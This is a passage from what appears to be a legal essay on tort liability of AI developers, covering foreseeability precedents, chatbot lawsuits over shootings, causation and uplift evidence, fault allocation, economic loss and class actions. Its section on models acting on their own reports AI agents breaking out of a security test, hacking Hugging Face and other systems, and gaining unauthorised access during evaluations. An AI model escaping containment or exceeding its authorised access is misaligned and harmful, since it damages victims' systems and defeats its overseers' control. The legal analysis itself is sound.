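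The bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 contained ammonium nitrate. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims sued the company that had allegedly made the ammonium nitrate, claiming that ICI had sold explosive-grade material as fertiliser. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit, reasoning that very few people could obtain the ingredients for such a bomb and assemble it, so the sale had not created a recognisably high risk of this kind of crime.

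The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the World Trade Center, lost a similar suit over the 1993 bombing there. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), it argued that the manufacturers could have made their fertiliser harder to detonate, and that earlier fertiliser bombs had made the attack foreseeable. Another appeals court held that a few isolated attacks had not made this one foreseeable, and that the bombers had altered the product to make it explosive.

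The September 11 claimants did better in 2003, when Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss claims against airlines for carelessly screening passengers and against Boeing for cockpit doors that intruders could force open. The defendants argued that nobody had expected hijackers to use airliners as missiles. Hellerstein answered that a crash is a foreseeable result of a hijacking, whatever the hijackers intend, and that screening and cockpit doors are meant to stop hijackers. The death claims settled, so no jury decided whether the defendants had been careless.

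In 2005 a jury found the Port Authority 68% at fault for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the bombers 32%. The Port Authority's own security staff had warned in 1985 that terrorists could leave a car bomb in the garage under the towers, but it kept the garage open to the public. New York's highest court threw out the verdict in 2011 because governmental immunity covers a public body's decisions about policing and security. A private AI developer would not have that defence.

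### Helping a criminal knowingly

Some claimants go further than negligence and accuse a company of aiding the crime, which requires more than showing that the crime was foreseeable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism statute. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else and the family could not connect that service to the attack.

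The Court suggested that a seller might still be liable for supplying a terrorist group with sufficiently dangerous goods, and compared this to a 1943 case about a company that mailed far too much morphine to one doctor. A model that guides a user through a dangerous procedure gives more help than a platform that only hosts the user's posts. But the developer is liable only if it knew what it was assisting, and an automated answer that no employee has read will rarely prove that it knew.

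The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against gun manufacturers over criminal misuse of their products. One exception covers manufacturers that knowingly violate laws on the sale or marketing of guns. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), Connecticut's Supreme Court let families of the victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting use that exception to argue that the rifle's advertising had broken the state's unfair trade practices law by promoting illegal violence. The manufacturer's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

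Mexico relied on the same exception in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) and lost. It alleged that American gunmakers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations did not amount to aiding and abetting, partly because Mexico had not tied the manufacturers to particular illegal sales. The families in *Soto* succeeded because they challenged the company's own advertising and did not have to prove that it knew about the gunman.

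No federal statute gives AI developers comparable immunity. *Taamneh* and the Mexico decision will still help them against claims that they aided a crime, but neither case decided what reasonable care requires in an ordinary negligence suit.

### A developer that has documented the danger

A developer's own test results undermine the reasoning that protected ICI from liability in *Gaines-Tabb*, where the court relied on how few people could build the bomb. A model that truly meets Anthropic's CB-1 threshold enables more people to carry out a biological attack, which makes such an attack easier to foresee. The Port Authority verdict suggests how jurors might react to an internal warning that describes roughly what later happened.

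Foreseeability does not prove carelessness, however. The same documents will describe the safeguards the developer tested and installed, and jurors may find them reasonable. An internal warning is most damaging when it identifies a cheap precaution that the company then did not take.

How easily the defendant could have intervened also helps explain the results. A fertiliser manufacturer sells through distributors and never meets the farmer or the bomber, whereas an airline's contractors see every passenger at the checkpoint. The developer of a hosted model is closer to the airline, because it handles each request on its servers and can refuse to answer or close an account. A developer that has published a model's weights is closer to the fertiliser manufacturer.

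The scale of an epidemic could also be an obstacle, because courts sometimes limit the number of people who can sue. A defendant who could foresee the type of harm is normally liable even if there is far more of it than anyone expected. But in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a tenant fell on dark stairs during the 1977 New York blackout, which the electricity company had caused through gross negligence. The state's highest court held that the company owed him no duty in the common areas of the building, where his landlord was the customer, because liability to everyone affected would have been crushing. A judge could use similar reasoning to reject claims from people infected late in an epidemic, although *Strauss* depended partly on the contracts between the company and its customers.

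### The Tumbler Ridge suits

Judges will soon have to apply these rules to chatbots. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. Bereaved families sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. The families allege that several employees had recommended contacting the Canadian police, according to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*.

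OpenAI replied that the account had not met its threshold for a report, which was a credible risk of serious physical harm. Altman has apologised for the failure to alert the police. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that suits filed later in the year blame the company's global affairs team for overruling the recommendation, which OpenAI denies.

In November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits, including those of the province and the school district. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the company's arguments that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn anyone. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on the California rule from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that a psychotherapist must take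 reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

Another obstacle for Stacey is that California generally limits the *Tarasoff* duty to reasonably identifiable victims. OpenAI says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). But the claimants do not rely only on the failure to warn. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that one suit alleges ChatGPT deepened the shooter's fixation on violence and pushed her towards the attack. Because this claim concerns OpenAI's own product, it does not require a special relationship.

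On 3 December, with the motion to dismiss still pending, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed. She ordered the parties to put most of them on the public record after removing instructions for making weapons, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She scheduled a hearing for 17 December on whether the litigation belongs in British Columbia instead. The individual claimants oppose the move, arguing in part that the province's wrongful death rules could limit some families' damages to little more than funeral costs.

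Canadian authorities are also investigating. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its dealings with the shooter, and the company has challenged the order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The future of the province's own suit is uncertain after a change of government. The attorney general who launched it has called on her successors to continue it (CityNews, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*, 2026).

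### The Florida State suits and investigation

Phoenix Ikner is charged with killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors say he had asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest and how many victims it would take to attract media attention, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). OpenAI has responded to the resulting suits by saying it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. The latest reported step was the company's renewed motion to dismiss the amended complaints.

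The two sets of suits differ in what OpenAI knew before the attacks. Its staff had reviewed Van Rootselaar's account months earlier, whereas OpenAI says it identified Ikner's account only after the Florida shooting. The Tumbler Ridge claimants therefore have better evidence of specific knowledge. The Florida claimants can cite questions Ikner allegedly asked within hours or minutes of the shooting, but they must argue that OpenAI should have had a system that detected them.

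If knowledge alone created liability, a developer could protect itself by not monitoring how customers use its model. Ramakrishnan worries about the same incentive in safety research, because investigating and disclosing a risk also creates evidence for future claimants. A court can reduce the problem by treating inadequate monitoring as careless in itself, as the Florida claimants want. The court would then have to decide how closely a company should read its customers' private conversations.

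Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting in April 2026. He has said that if a human had given Ikner the same answers, he would charge that person with murder (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*). In September, with the investigation still under way, Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (CBS News, *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*). His separate civil suit had gone to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

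### Would the attack have happened anyway?

OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT gave Ikner facts available from public sources online, according to CNA's *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* (2026). This is partly an argument about but-for causation. If the attacker would have found the same information with a search engine, the chatbot's answer made no difference.

The best experimental evidence on this point for biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. About four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with about five without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

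A developer would cite this result in its defence. However, only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. Participants with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They tested novices using models from mid-2025, so the trial did not measure what a 2026 model would add or how much a trained biologist would gain.

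These figures can be compared with the standard of proof. Write q for the probability that an attack succeeds given the developer's breach, and r for the probability if the developer had taken proper care. Assume that every attacker who would have succeeded without the breach would also succeed with it. The share of successful attacks that the breach caused is then

(q − r) / q = 1 − r/q.

This share exceeds one half only if q is more than twice r. A claimant with only statistical evidence must therefore show that the breach more than doubled the chance of success. Courts have often used the same threshold for drugs and toxic chemicals. If the breach multiplied the chance by 1.4, the share is only 29%. The top of the plausible range, 2.62, gives 62%, which would be enough, while the bottom gives the claimant nothing.

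An expert for the bystander could reply that gains multiply across the steps of an attack. If three independent steps each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become about 2.7 times as likely to succeed (1.4³ ≈ 2.7). That is a reasonable argument for collecting better data, but the trial measured completion of a sequence directly and found no such gain.

The trial also compared people who had models with people who did not, which is not quite the comparison that a negligence claim requires. A court would ask how the attacker would have fared without the model, if the breach was releasing it at all, or with a better classifier, if the breach was a weak one. The attacker might have got past the better classifier too. The developer will add that the attacker could have used a competitor's model or an open-weight one. As the number of capable models grows, it becomes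 harder to prove that any single developer's breach caused the harm.

The bystander can make a stronger case with evidence about the particular attacker. A conversation log might show that he had failed at a step for weeks, received a correction from the model, and then succeeded. Experts could testify about whether he was likely to find that correction elsewhere, and his searches and purchases would show what he already knew. The developer's own studies of uplift would help explain the log. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the province and the school district say the shooter's history with ChatGPT includes more than 29,000 messages, according to Infobae. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on his own computer might leave no log.

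Some judges would help the bystander with the remaining gap in proving causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died after a naval hospital's pharmacy had given her double the maximum dose of a drug. Nobody could prove that the usual dose would have spared her. A federal appeals court held that when an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of injury more likely, and that injury follows, the trial court may infer causation unless the defendant produces evidence against it. A safeguard against biological misuse is meant to make such attacks less likely, so the bystander could make the same argument about a missing safeguard.

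Causation looks different in the claims about encouragement and failure to warn. Pointing to publicly available facts does not rebut an allegation that a chatbot encouraged a user to act. For the failure to warn, the claimants must show what the police would have done if warned. The police in British Columbia had previously detained Van Rootselaar under mental health law, and the claimants allege that the authorities had temporarily removed guns from her home, as CBS News reports. That history makes it more believable that the police would have acted again, but it also lets OpenAI argue that the police already knew she was dangerous.

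### When a model acts on its own

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Other incidents soon came to light. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) mentions intrusions into a software repository and an Australian government website that held health information, and attempted intrusions into two US federal agencies. Anthropic and Google reported that their own models had gained unauthorised access during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

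A human who did these things deliberately could face prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. The Act also lets victims sue, usually if their losses reach $5,000 in a year. But it applies to a person who *intentionally* enters a computer without authorisation. The law does not recognise a model as a person with intentions, and the company may not have wanted the intrusion or known about it. Nor can victims sue under the Act for negligent software design, which it expressly excludes. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human while nobody was liable. A Senate bill would hold developers responsible for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

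Criminal law has the same difficulty with crimes other than hacking. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers an AI agent that receives a lawful goal from its user and commits a crime to achieve it, perhaps by hiring people who don't know they are helping to commit it. The user, the hired people and the developer may all lack the intent that the crime requires. Krook calls this a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Krook proposes filling the gap partly with strict liability offences.

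A claimant could try to prove intent from what the company knew. In tort law, a person intends a result if he is substantially certain that it will follow from his actions. A developer that keeps running agents under the same conditions after several have broken out comes closer to that standard than one whose agents never have. Even then, knowing that some of many thousands of runs will probably go wrong is different from knowing that one will enter a particular company's network. Courts have usually been reluctant to treat a statistical expectation of harm as intent.

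Negligence fits the hospital case much better because it requires no intent. The patient's family do not need a study of uplift, since the model itself carried out the attack. They must still prove that proper containment would have stopped the attack and that the patient would have survived with prompt treatment. Proximate cause should be easier to establish than in the pathogen case, because no human criminal intervened and poor containment is careless precisely because a model might escape. After the summer of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

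The hospital's claim is weaker than the family's. It can recover for physical damage to its equipment, but the economic loss rule may bar a claim for cancelled operations and overtime. Courts disagree about whether data corruption counts as property damage. Ramakrishnan's proposed extension of the duty of care would help the hospital. The developer could try to reduce either award by blaming the hospital for poor security.

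### Who has sued over the intrusions

None of the organisations whose systems the agents entered is publicly known to have sued. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September. Hugging Face, which worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach, is not a party to the suit. LASST relies on the state's hacking statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly" gains access without permission or causes such access. To show knowledge, LASST alleges that OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test and supervised the agents poorly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST also claims the company already knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

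LASST also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's argument that OpenAI was both developer and deployer and is therefore responsible. Even without that defense available to OpenAI, LASST must still prove the knowledge that the hacking statute requires, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

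LASST's standing to sue is another weak point. It did not own the computers, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and counts the staff time it spent responding to the incident as its loss. The state's Supreme Court accepted a comparable theory from a doctors' association in 2023. Even if LASST won, OpenAI would not have to pay for the damage, because private claimants under that law can obtain injunctions and restitution but not damages.

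The states have also asked for court orders. In September Uthmeier cited the intrusions in requesting an injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November for public nuisance and breach of consumer protection law. He counts 80 known incidents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Public authorities can bring such claims without proving that they were hacked themselves, which matters when the victims prefer to stay out of court.

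### Dividing fault between developer and deployer

OpenAI was running its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so no other company could share the blame. Most businesses, however, use models that another company trained. Suppose a logistics company gives an agent broad internet access and tells it to speed up deliveries. In doing so, the agent attacks a hospital's network. The developer trained the model and set its limits, while the logistics company chose the goal and the permissions. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents for deciding which of them should pay.

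Ordinary negligence law would let a jury assign each company a percentage of the fault. The developer's share should rise if its tests revealed the behaviour and it did not tell its customers. The deployer's share should rise if it ignored a warning, switched off a safeguard or gave the agent more access than the job required. A contract between the two companies can shift the cost from one to the other, but it cannot limit what the hospital may claim.

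Suppose the attack destroys equipment worth $100 million, and the jury puts 60% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the logistics company and 10% on the hospital. The logistics company can pay only $5 million.

| Rule | Developer pays | Logistics company pays | Hospital receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $60m | $5m | $65m |
| Joint and several liability | $85m | $5m | $90m |

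Under joint and several liability, the developer has to pay a customer's share of the damages if the customer cannot. The developer therefore has a reason to check who is using its most capable models and to limit what they can do with them. If each company owes only its own share, the hospital bears the unpaid part, and the developer has less reason to care whether its customers are solvent.

The same choice of rule matters even more in the pathogen case, because the attacker will almost certainly be unable to pay. A jury might well blame him more than the developer. In states that let the jury assign him most of the fault and make the developer pay only its own share, the bystander could win and still recover little. The *Restatement (Third)* recommends that a defendant who failed to protect someone against the specific risk of an intentional wrong be liable for the wrongdoer's share as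 well as its own. Not every state follows this rule, so the amount the developer owes could depend heavily on where the bystander sues.

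## Losses spread thinly over many victims

In the pathogen and hospital cases, a victim with a serious injury could point to one event. Much of the harm that AI models could do would be diffuse. It would add up to a large total, but it would reach so many people, or blend so thoroughly with harm from other causes, that hardly anyone could recover for it. This threatens the second premise, that victims can prove their losses and what caused them. Harm can be diffuse in three ways, each with its own obstacle:

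- The losses are small. If a criminal uses a model to take $300 from each of a million people, every victim may have a good claim, but suing costs more than $300.
- Nobody can trace the losses. If a model makes fraud more common, no victim can show that he would have escaped without it, so every claim fails the but-for test.
- The losses are purely financial. If a cyberattack stops card payments for three days, shops lose sales without any injury or damage to property, and the economic loss rule bars most of their claims.

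Online fraud often has all three features at once.

### Small losses and class actions

In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. A victim who lost $300 would need a lawyer and an expert to explain what was wrong with the model's safeguards. The expert alone would cost many times the award, and a lawyer working for a third of the winnings would earn $100. Small claims courts let people sue without a lawyer, but victims would still need evidence. It therefore makes sense for each victim not to sue, and a developer whose carelessness cost the public $300 million pays no damages.

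A class action lets one victim sue on behalf of the others. The lawyers then work for a share of $300 million, which is easily enough to pay the experts. But a federal court will allow a class suit for damages only if the questions common to the members outweigh those particular to each, and if no other procedure would be better. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement over asbestos, partly because the members had been exposed to different asbestos products, in different ways and over different periods.

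Class actions work best when one mistake affects everyone in the same way, as when a faulty update crashes every computer that receives it. Fraud is harder because a capable model can write a different lie for every target. The developer will say that the court must examine each lie separately, along with each victim's reasons for believing it. The victims can answer that their complaint is about the developer's safeguards, which were the same for all of them. That might persuade a judge to try the question of carelessness once for the whole class, but causation and the size of the loss would still vary from victim to victim.

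Contracts can also rule out a class action. Since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a company can generally require its customers to arbitrate disputes one at a time. Such a clause would bind a developer's users but not the strangers a user defrauds, so it is less of an obstacle in misuse cases than in ordinary consumer complaints.

A settlement's deterrent effect depends almost entirely on how much the developer pays, not on how much reaches the victims. But some settlements pay only class members who file a claim, and many people will not fill in a form for a small cheque. If the unclaimed money goes back to the developer, the settlement deters less.

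### The economic loss rule

In October 2015, natural gas began leaking from an underground storage site near Los Angeles. The leak lasted four months, and about 15,000 people moved out of the area. Local businesses, including a martial arts school and a day care centre, sued Southern California Gas Company for the income they lost when their customers left. None of the businesses named in the suit claimed that the gas had injured anyone or damaged their property.

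The trial judge let the claims proceed, relying on the usual economic case for liability, but California's Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, Cuéllar (2019) explained for the court that financial losses spread much further than physical ones. The claimants wanted to limit the class to businesses within five miles of the site, which would compensate a shop 4.9 miles away but not one 5.1 miles away. A supplier ten miles away and employees who lived elsewhere might also have lost income. The losses also had no clear end date, because the businesses said trade would never return to normal while the site remained in use.

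Liability without a clear limit could drive companies out of useful activities, and insurers would struggle to price it. A shop knows roughly what it earns in a month, so it can insure its own income more cheaply than the gas company can insure everyone's. The five-mile limit followed the evacuation zone, and Cuéllar also worried that a company that owed money to every business in the zone would have a reason to press for a smaller evacuation.

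California makes an exception when the defendant was carrying out a transaction meant to benefit the claimant. For instance, a restaurant could recover lost income from a contractor who was late renovating its premises, even though the landlord had hired him. New Jersey goes further and protects any identifiable group that the defendant had particular reason to expect it would harm, but other states have mostly declined to follow.

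Cuéllar called the rule the "least-worst" one available and left open whether the same problems arise in cyberspace. He cited *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees sue their employer over financial losses from a data breach. *Dittman* would be less helpful to people whom a model might help to defraud, because they are not a known and limited group as the employees were.

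The rule can reverse a developer's decision about safety. In the first worked example, a $4 million safeguard halved a 1% chance of a $2 billion loss, which saved the developer $10 million in expected damages. If 90% of that loss is purely financial, the developer can owe no more than $200 million. The safeguard then saves it only $1 million, so it leaves the safeguard out. The safeguard pays for itself only if at least 40% of the loss is recoverable.

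This calculation assumes that lost income measures the harm to society, which is often untrue. When the residents near the leak moved away, they ate in other restaurants, which gained some of what the local ones had lost. Making the gas company pay for all the local restaurants' lost income would therefore have overstated the harm. This defence of the rule is weaker for a cyberattack that stops payments across a country, because customers would have few open shops to go to instead.

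The gas company faced other costs. It told the court that it had spent about $450 million on remedial measures and agreed to pay local authorities another $120 million, and that about 50,000 people were suing it for property damage. A cyberattack may produce far fewer property damage claims. A grocer whose freezers failed could sue over the spoiled food, while a neighbouring business whose card reader stopped working might lose more money and recover nothing.

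### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective software update that crashed about 8.5 million computers. The outage was an accident, but its effects resembled those of a large cyberattack. Parametrix, which insures businesses against outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and puts its own loss at more than $500 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026).

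CrowdStrike has paid far less than that. The *Commitments and Contingencies* note in its March 2026 annual report records about $178 million in outage-related expenses over two financial years, after insurance. That is about 3% of Parametrix's estimate, and some of it went on legal and professional fees. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and says insurance will cover all of them. It separately gave customers "commitment packages", which were commercial concessions rather than damages.

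Contracts explain much of the gap. Software contracts usually cap what the seller owes, often at roughly the fees the customer has paid, and courts generally enforce the caps. In many states, a version of the economic loss rule also prevents customers from getting around the contract by suing in tort for the same financial loss.

Delta has tried to avoid these limits by alleging gross negligence, which is worse than ordinary carelessness and makes courts less willing to enforce a cap on damages. It says that CrowdStrike hardly tested the update and did not release it in stages. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a Georgia judge ruled in May 2025 that Delta could try to prove gross negligence. The judge also let Delta pursue a claim for computer trespass. The product liability claim failed, and the contract may still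 cap the damages, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

CrowdStrike argues that its subscription agreement authorised it to update Delta's computers, as ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* reports. It also blames Delta's slow recovery on the airline's outdated systems and refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. United Airlines cancelled only about 1,500 flights, which gives some support to CrowdStrike's argument about the recovery. As of June 2026, the two companies' lawsuits against each other were pending.

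Some customers may have recovered money elsewhere. United's cyber insurer, which has an interest in not paying, told a federal court that it owed nothing because third parties had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

Stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, and their losses were small: hotel rooms, taxis, a house-sitter, wear on a car. They brought a class action for negligence and public nuisance. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2025), dismissed it without reaching the economic loss rule or deciding whether the passengers could sue as a class. Federal law bars states from regulating airline services, and the court held that the suit would in effect do so, partly because it would give CrowdStrike an incentive to change its practices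 for airlines and charge them more. Under the economic theory of deterrence, liability is meant to produce both of those responses.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit also ruled against the passengers in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), without giving reasons. *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that one of them asked the Supreme Court in September 2026 to take the case, arguing that federal appeals courts disagree about how far the airline statute reaches. The statute would not protect a developer whose model disrupted hospitals or banks, but the passengers' case shows that a class action can fail for reasons unrelated to its size.

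### Losses that nobody can trace

Suppose a city has 1,000 frauds a year, each costing the victim $10,000. A developer releases a model with careless safeguards, nothing else changes, and the next year the city has 1,400 frauds. The model caused 400 of them, but these look like the rest, so no victim knows whether it helped the person who deceived him. Each victim has a 29% chance (400 in 1,400) of being one whose fraud the model caused. To win in court, a victim must show that the model "more likely than not" caused his loss, so all 1,400 would lose their cases and the developer would pay nothing for $4 million of harm.

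The same arithmetic applied to a single biological attack, but the bystander in that case could look for evidence in the attacker's conversations and purchases. The police never find most online fraudsters, so their victims may have only the statistics as evidence.

One proposed reform is proportional liability, under which each victim recovers their loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. Each of the 1,400 victims would receive about $2,857, and the developer would pay $4 million in total. The table compares this with the usual standard, assuming that every victim sues.

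| Frauds after release | Caused by the model | Chance for each victim | Developer pays under the usual standard | Developer pays under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 400 | 29% | $0 | $4m |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | $0 | $10m |
| 2,100 | 1,100 | 52% | $21m | $11m |

Under the usual standard, the developer pays nothing until the model more than doubles the number of frauds, and then it pays for all of them, including the 1,000 that would have happened anyway. In every row, proportional liability charges the developer for the harm it caused, but it compensates victims less accurately. In the first row, 1,000 people receive money from a company that did them no harm, while the 400 people the model harmed recover only 29% of their losses.

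American courts already do something similar in medical cases. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor failed to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer when the patient still had a 37.5% chance of survival. The patient would probably have died anyway, but the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award of 37.5% of the damages for his death. It limited the ruling to medical malpractice, where doctors often have good survival statistics.

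Fraud statistics are worse, because nobody can observe how many frauds the city would have had without the model. If a data leak would have raised the number to 1,200 anyway, the model caused only 200 of the 1,400 frauds, and at $10,000 each the developer should pay $2 million. If the claim is for negligence, and the same model with proper safeguards would have led to 1,250 frauds, the developer's carelessness caused 150 and it should pay $1.5 million.

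These disputes would be expensive, but the usual standard is not accurate either. When the true figure is $4 million, any estimate between zero and $8 million is closer than an award of nothing. More seriously, proportional liability deals only with causation. A victim would not hire experts to recover $2,857, so the case would need a class action, and the economic loss rule could still defeat it.

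### Market-share liability

In other cases, victims know what kind of product injured them but not which company made it. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her, and Sindell later developed tumours. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made her mother's pills.

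Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models resemble one another, and some harms may take years to appear. She also expects it to encourage companies to keep track of the products they release. But she acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply it beyond cases involving the drug DES, partly because they require the products to be interchangeable.

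There is a good reason for that requirement. Pills made to the same formula carried the same risk, so a company that sold 20% of them probably caused about 20% of the injuries. AI models differ in how easily people can misuse them. Suppose the 400 extra frauds came from two models, one with strong safeguards and one with weak ones:

| Model | Share of usage | Frauds caused | Harm caused | Pays by market share |
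|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | 80% | 100 | $1m | $3.2m |
| Weak safeguards | 20% | 300 | $3m | $0.8m |

The careful developer pays for most of the careless developer's harm, so the careless developer has little reason to improve. A safeguard that prevented 150 of its frauds would save the city $1.5 million but would save the careless developer only its 20% share, $300,000. New York's highest court gave a similar reason for rejecting market-share liability for handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), because guns are not identical and their makers' marketing practices had not all created the same risk.

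A court could adjust the shares by testing how often each model helps with fraud. In this example, the weaker model causes 12 times as many frauds for the same amount of use, so shares that reflected this difference would match the harm. But fraudsters may not behave like testers, and a developer could train its model to do well on the test. Usage is also hard to measure for open-weight models.

*Sindell* does not solve the causation problem in the fraud example either. The plaintiff in *Sindell* claimed that DES had caused her injury, whereas most of the city's fraud victims were not harmed by any model. A court would first have to use proportional liability to arrive at the $4 million, and then divide it between the developers. Both steps depart from ordinary causation, and judges have been reluctant to take either. A government suing for public nuisance might avoid some of these problems,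 because it can base its claim on harm to the public as a whole.

### Victims in other countries

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. Patients who get bad advice from the chatbot can sue the local company at home, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is also responsible.

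Foreign victims can usually sue an American developer in the state where it has its headquarters, but the judge may decline to hear the case if another country's courts seem much more suitable. This is also an issue in the Tumbler Ridge litigation. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, an American court sent the victims' suits to India. The company settled there for $470 million, although India had sought about $3.3 billion.

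Wherever the case is heard, the court must decide which country's law applies. Many countries use the law of the place where the damage occurred, so a cyberattack that harmed people in thirty countries could require the court to apply thirty different laws. Some would allow claims for purely financial loss, and others would exclude them, as the EU directive does. A single class action would then be much harder to run, because its members' claims would raise different legal questions.

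A victim who wins in a foreign court still has to collect the money. The leading American developers keep much of their property in the United States, which has signed but not ratified the 2019 Hague convention on enforcing foreign judgments. Most states will enforce a foreign award of damages if the foreign court was fair and had jurisdiction, with some exceptions. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. Even if he had won in Australia, a 2010 federal statute could have stopped him from collecting in California, because it bars American courts from enforcing most foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards.

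The EU's new product liability directive lets victims sue the EU importer or authorised representative of a manufacturer based outside the EU, although a representative may have little money of its own.

American victims of a Chinese model would face a similar problem. An American court could rule against a Chinese developer that served American customers, but Chinese courts have rarely enforced American judgments. The victims might have to rely on whatever property the company held in the United States, and a developer that only publishes model weights online may have none there.

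## What the opioid litigation achieved

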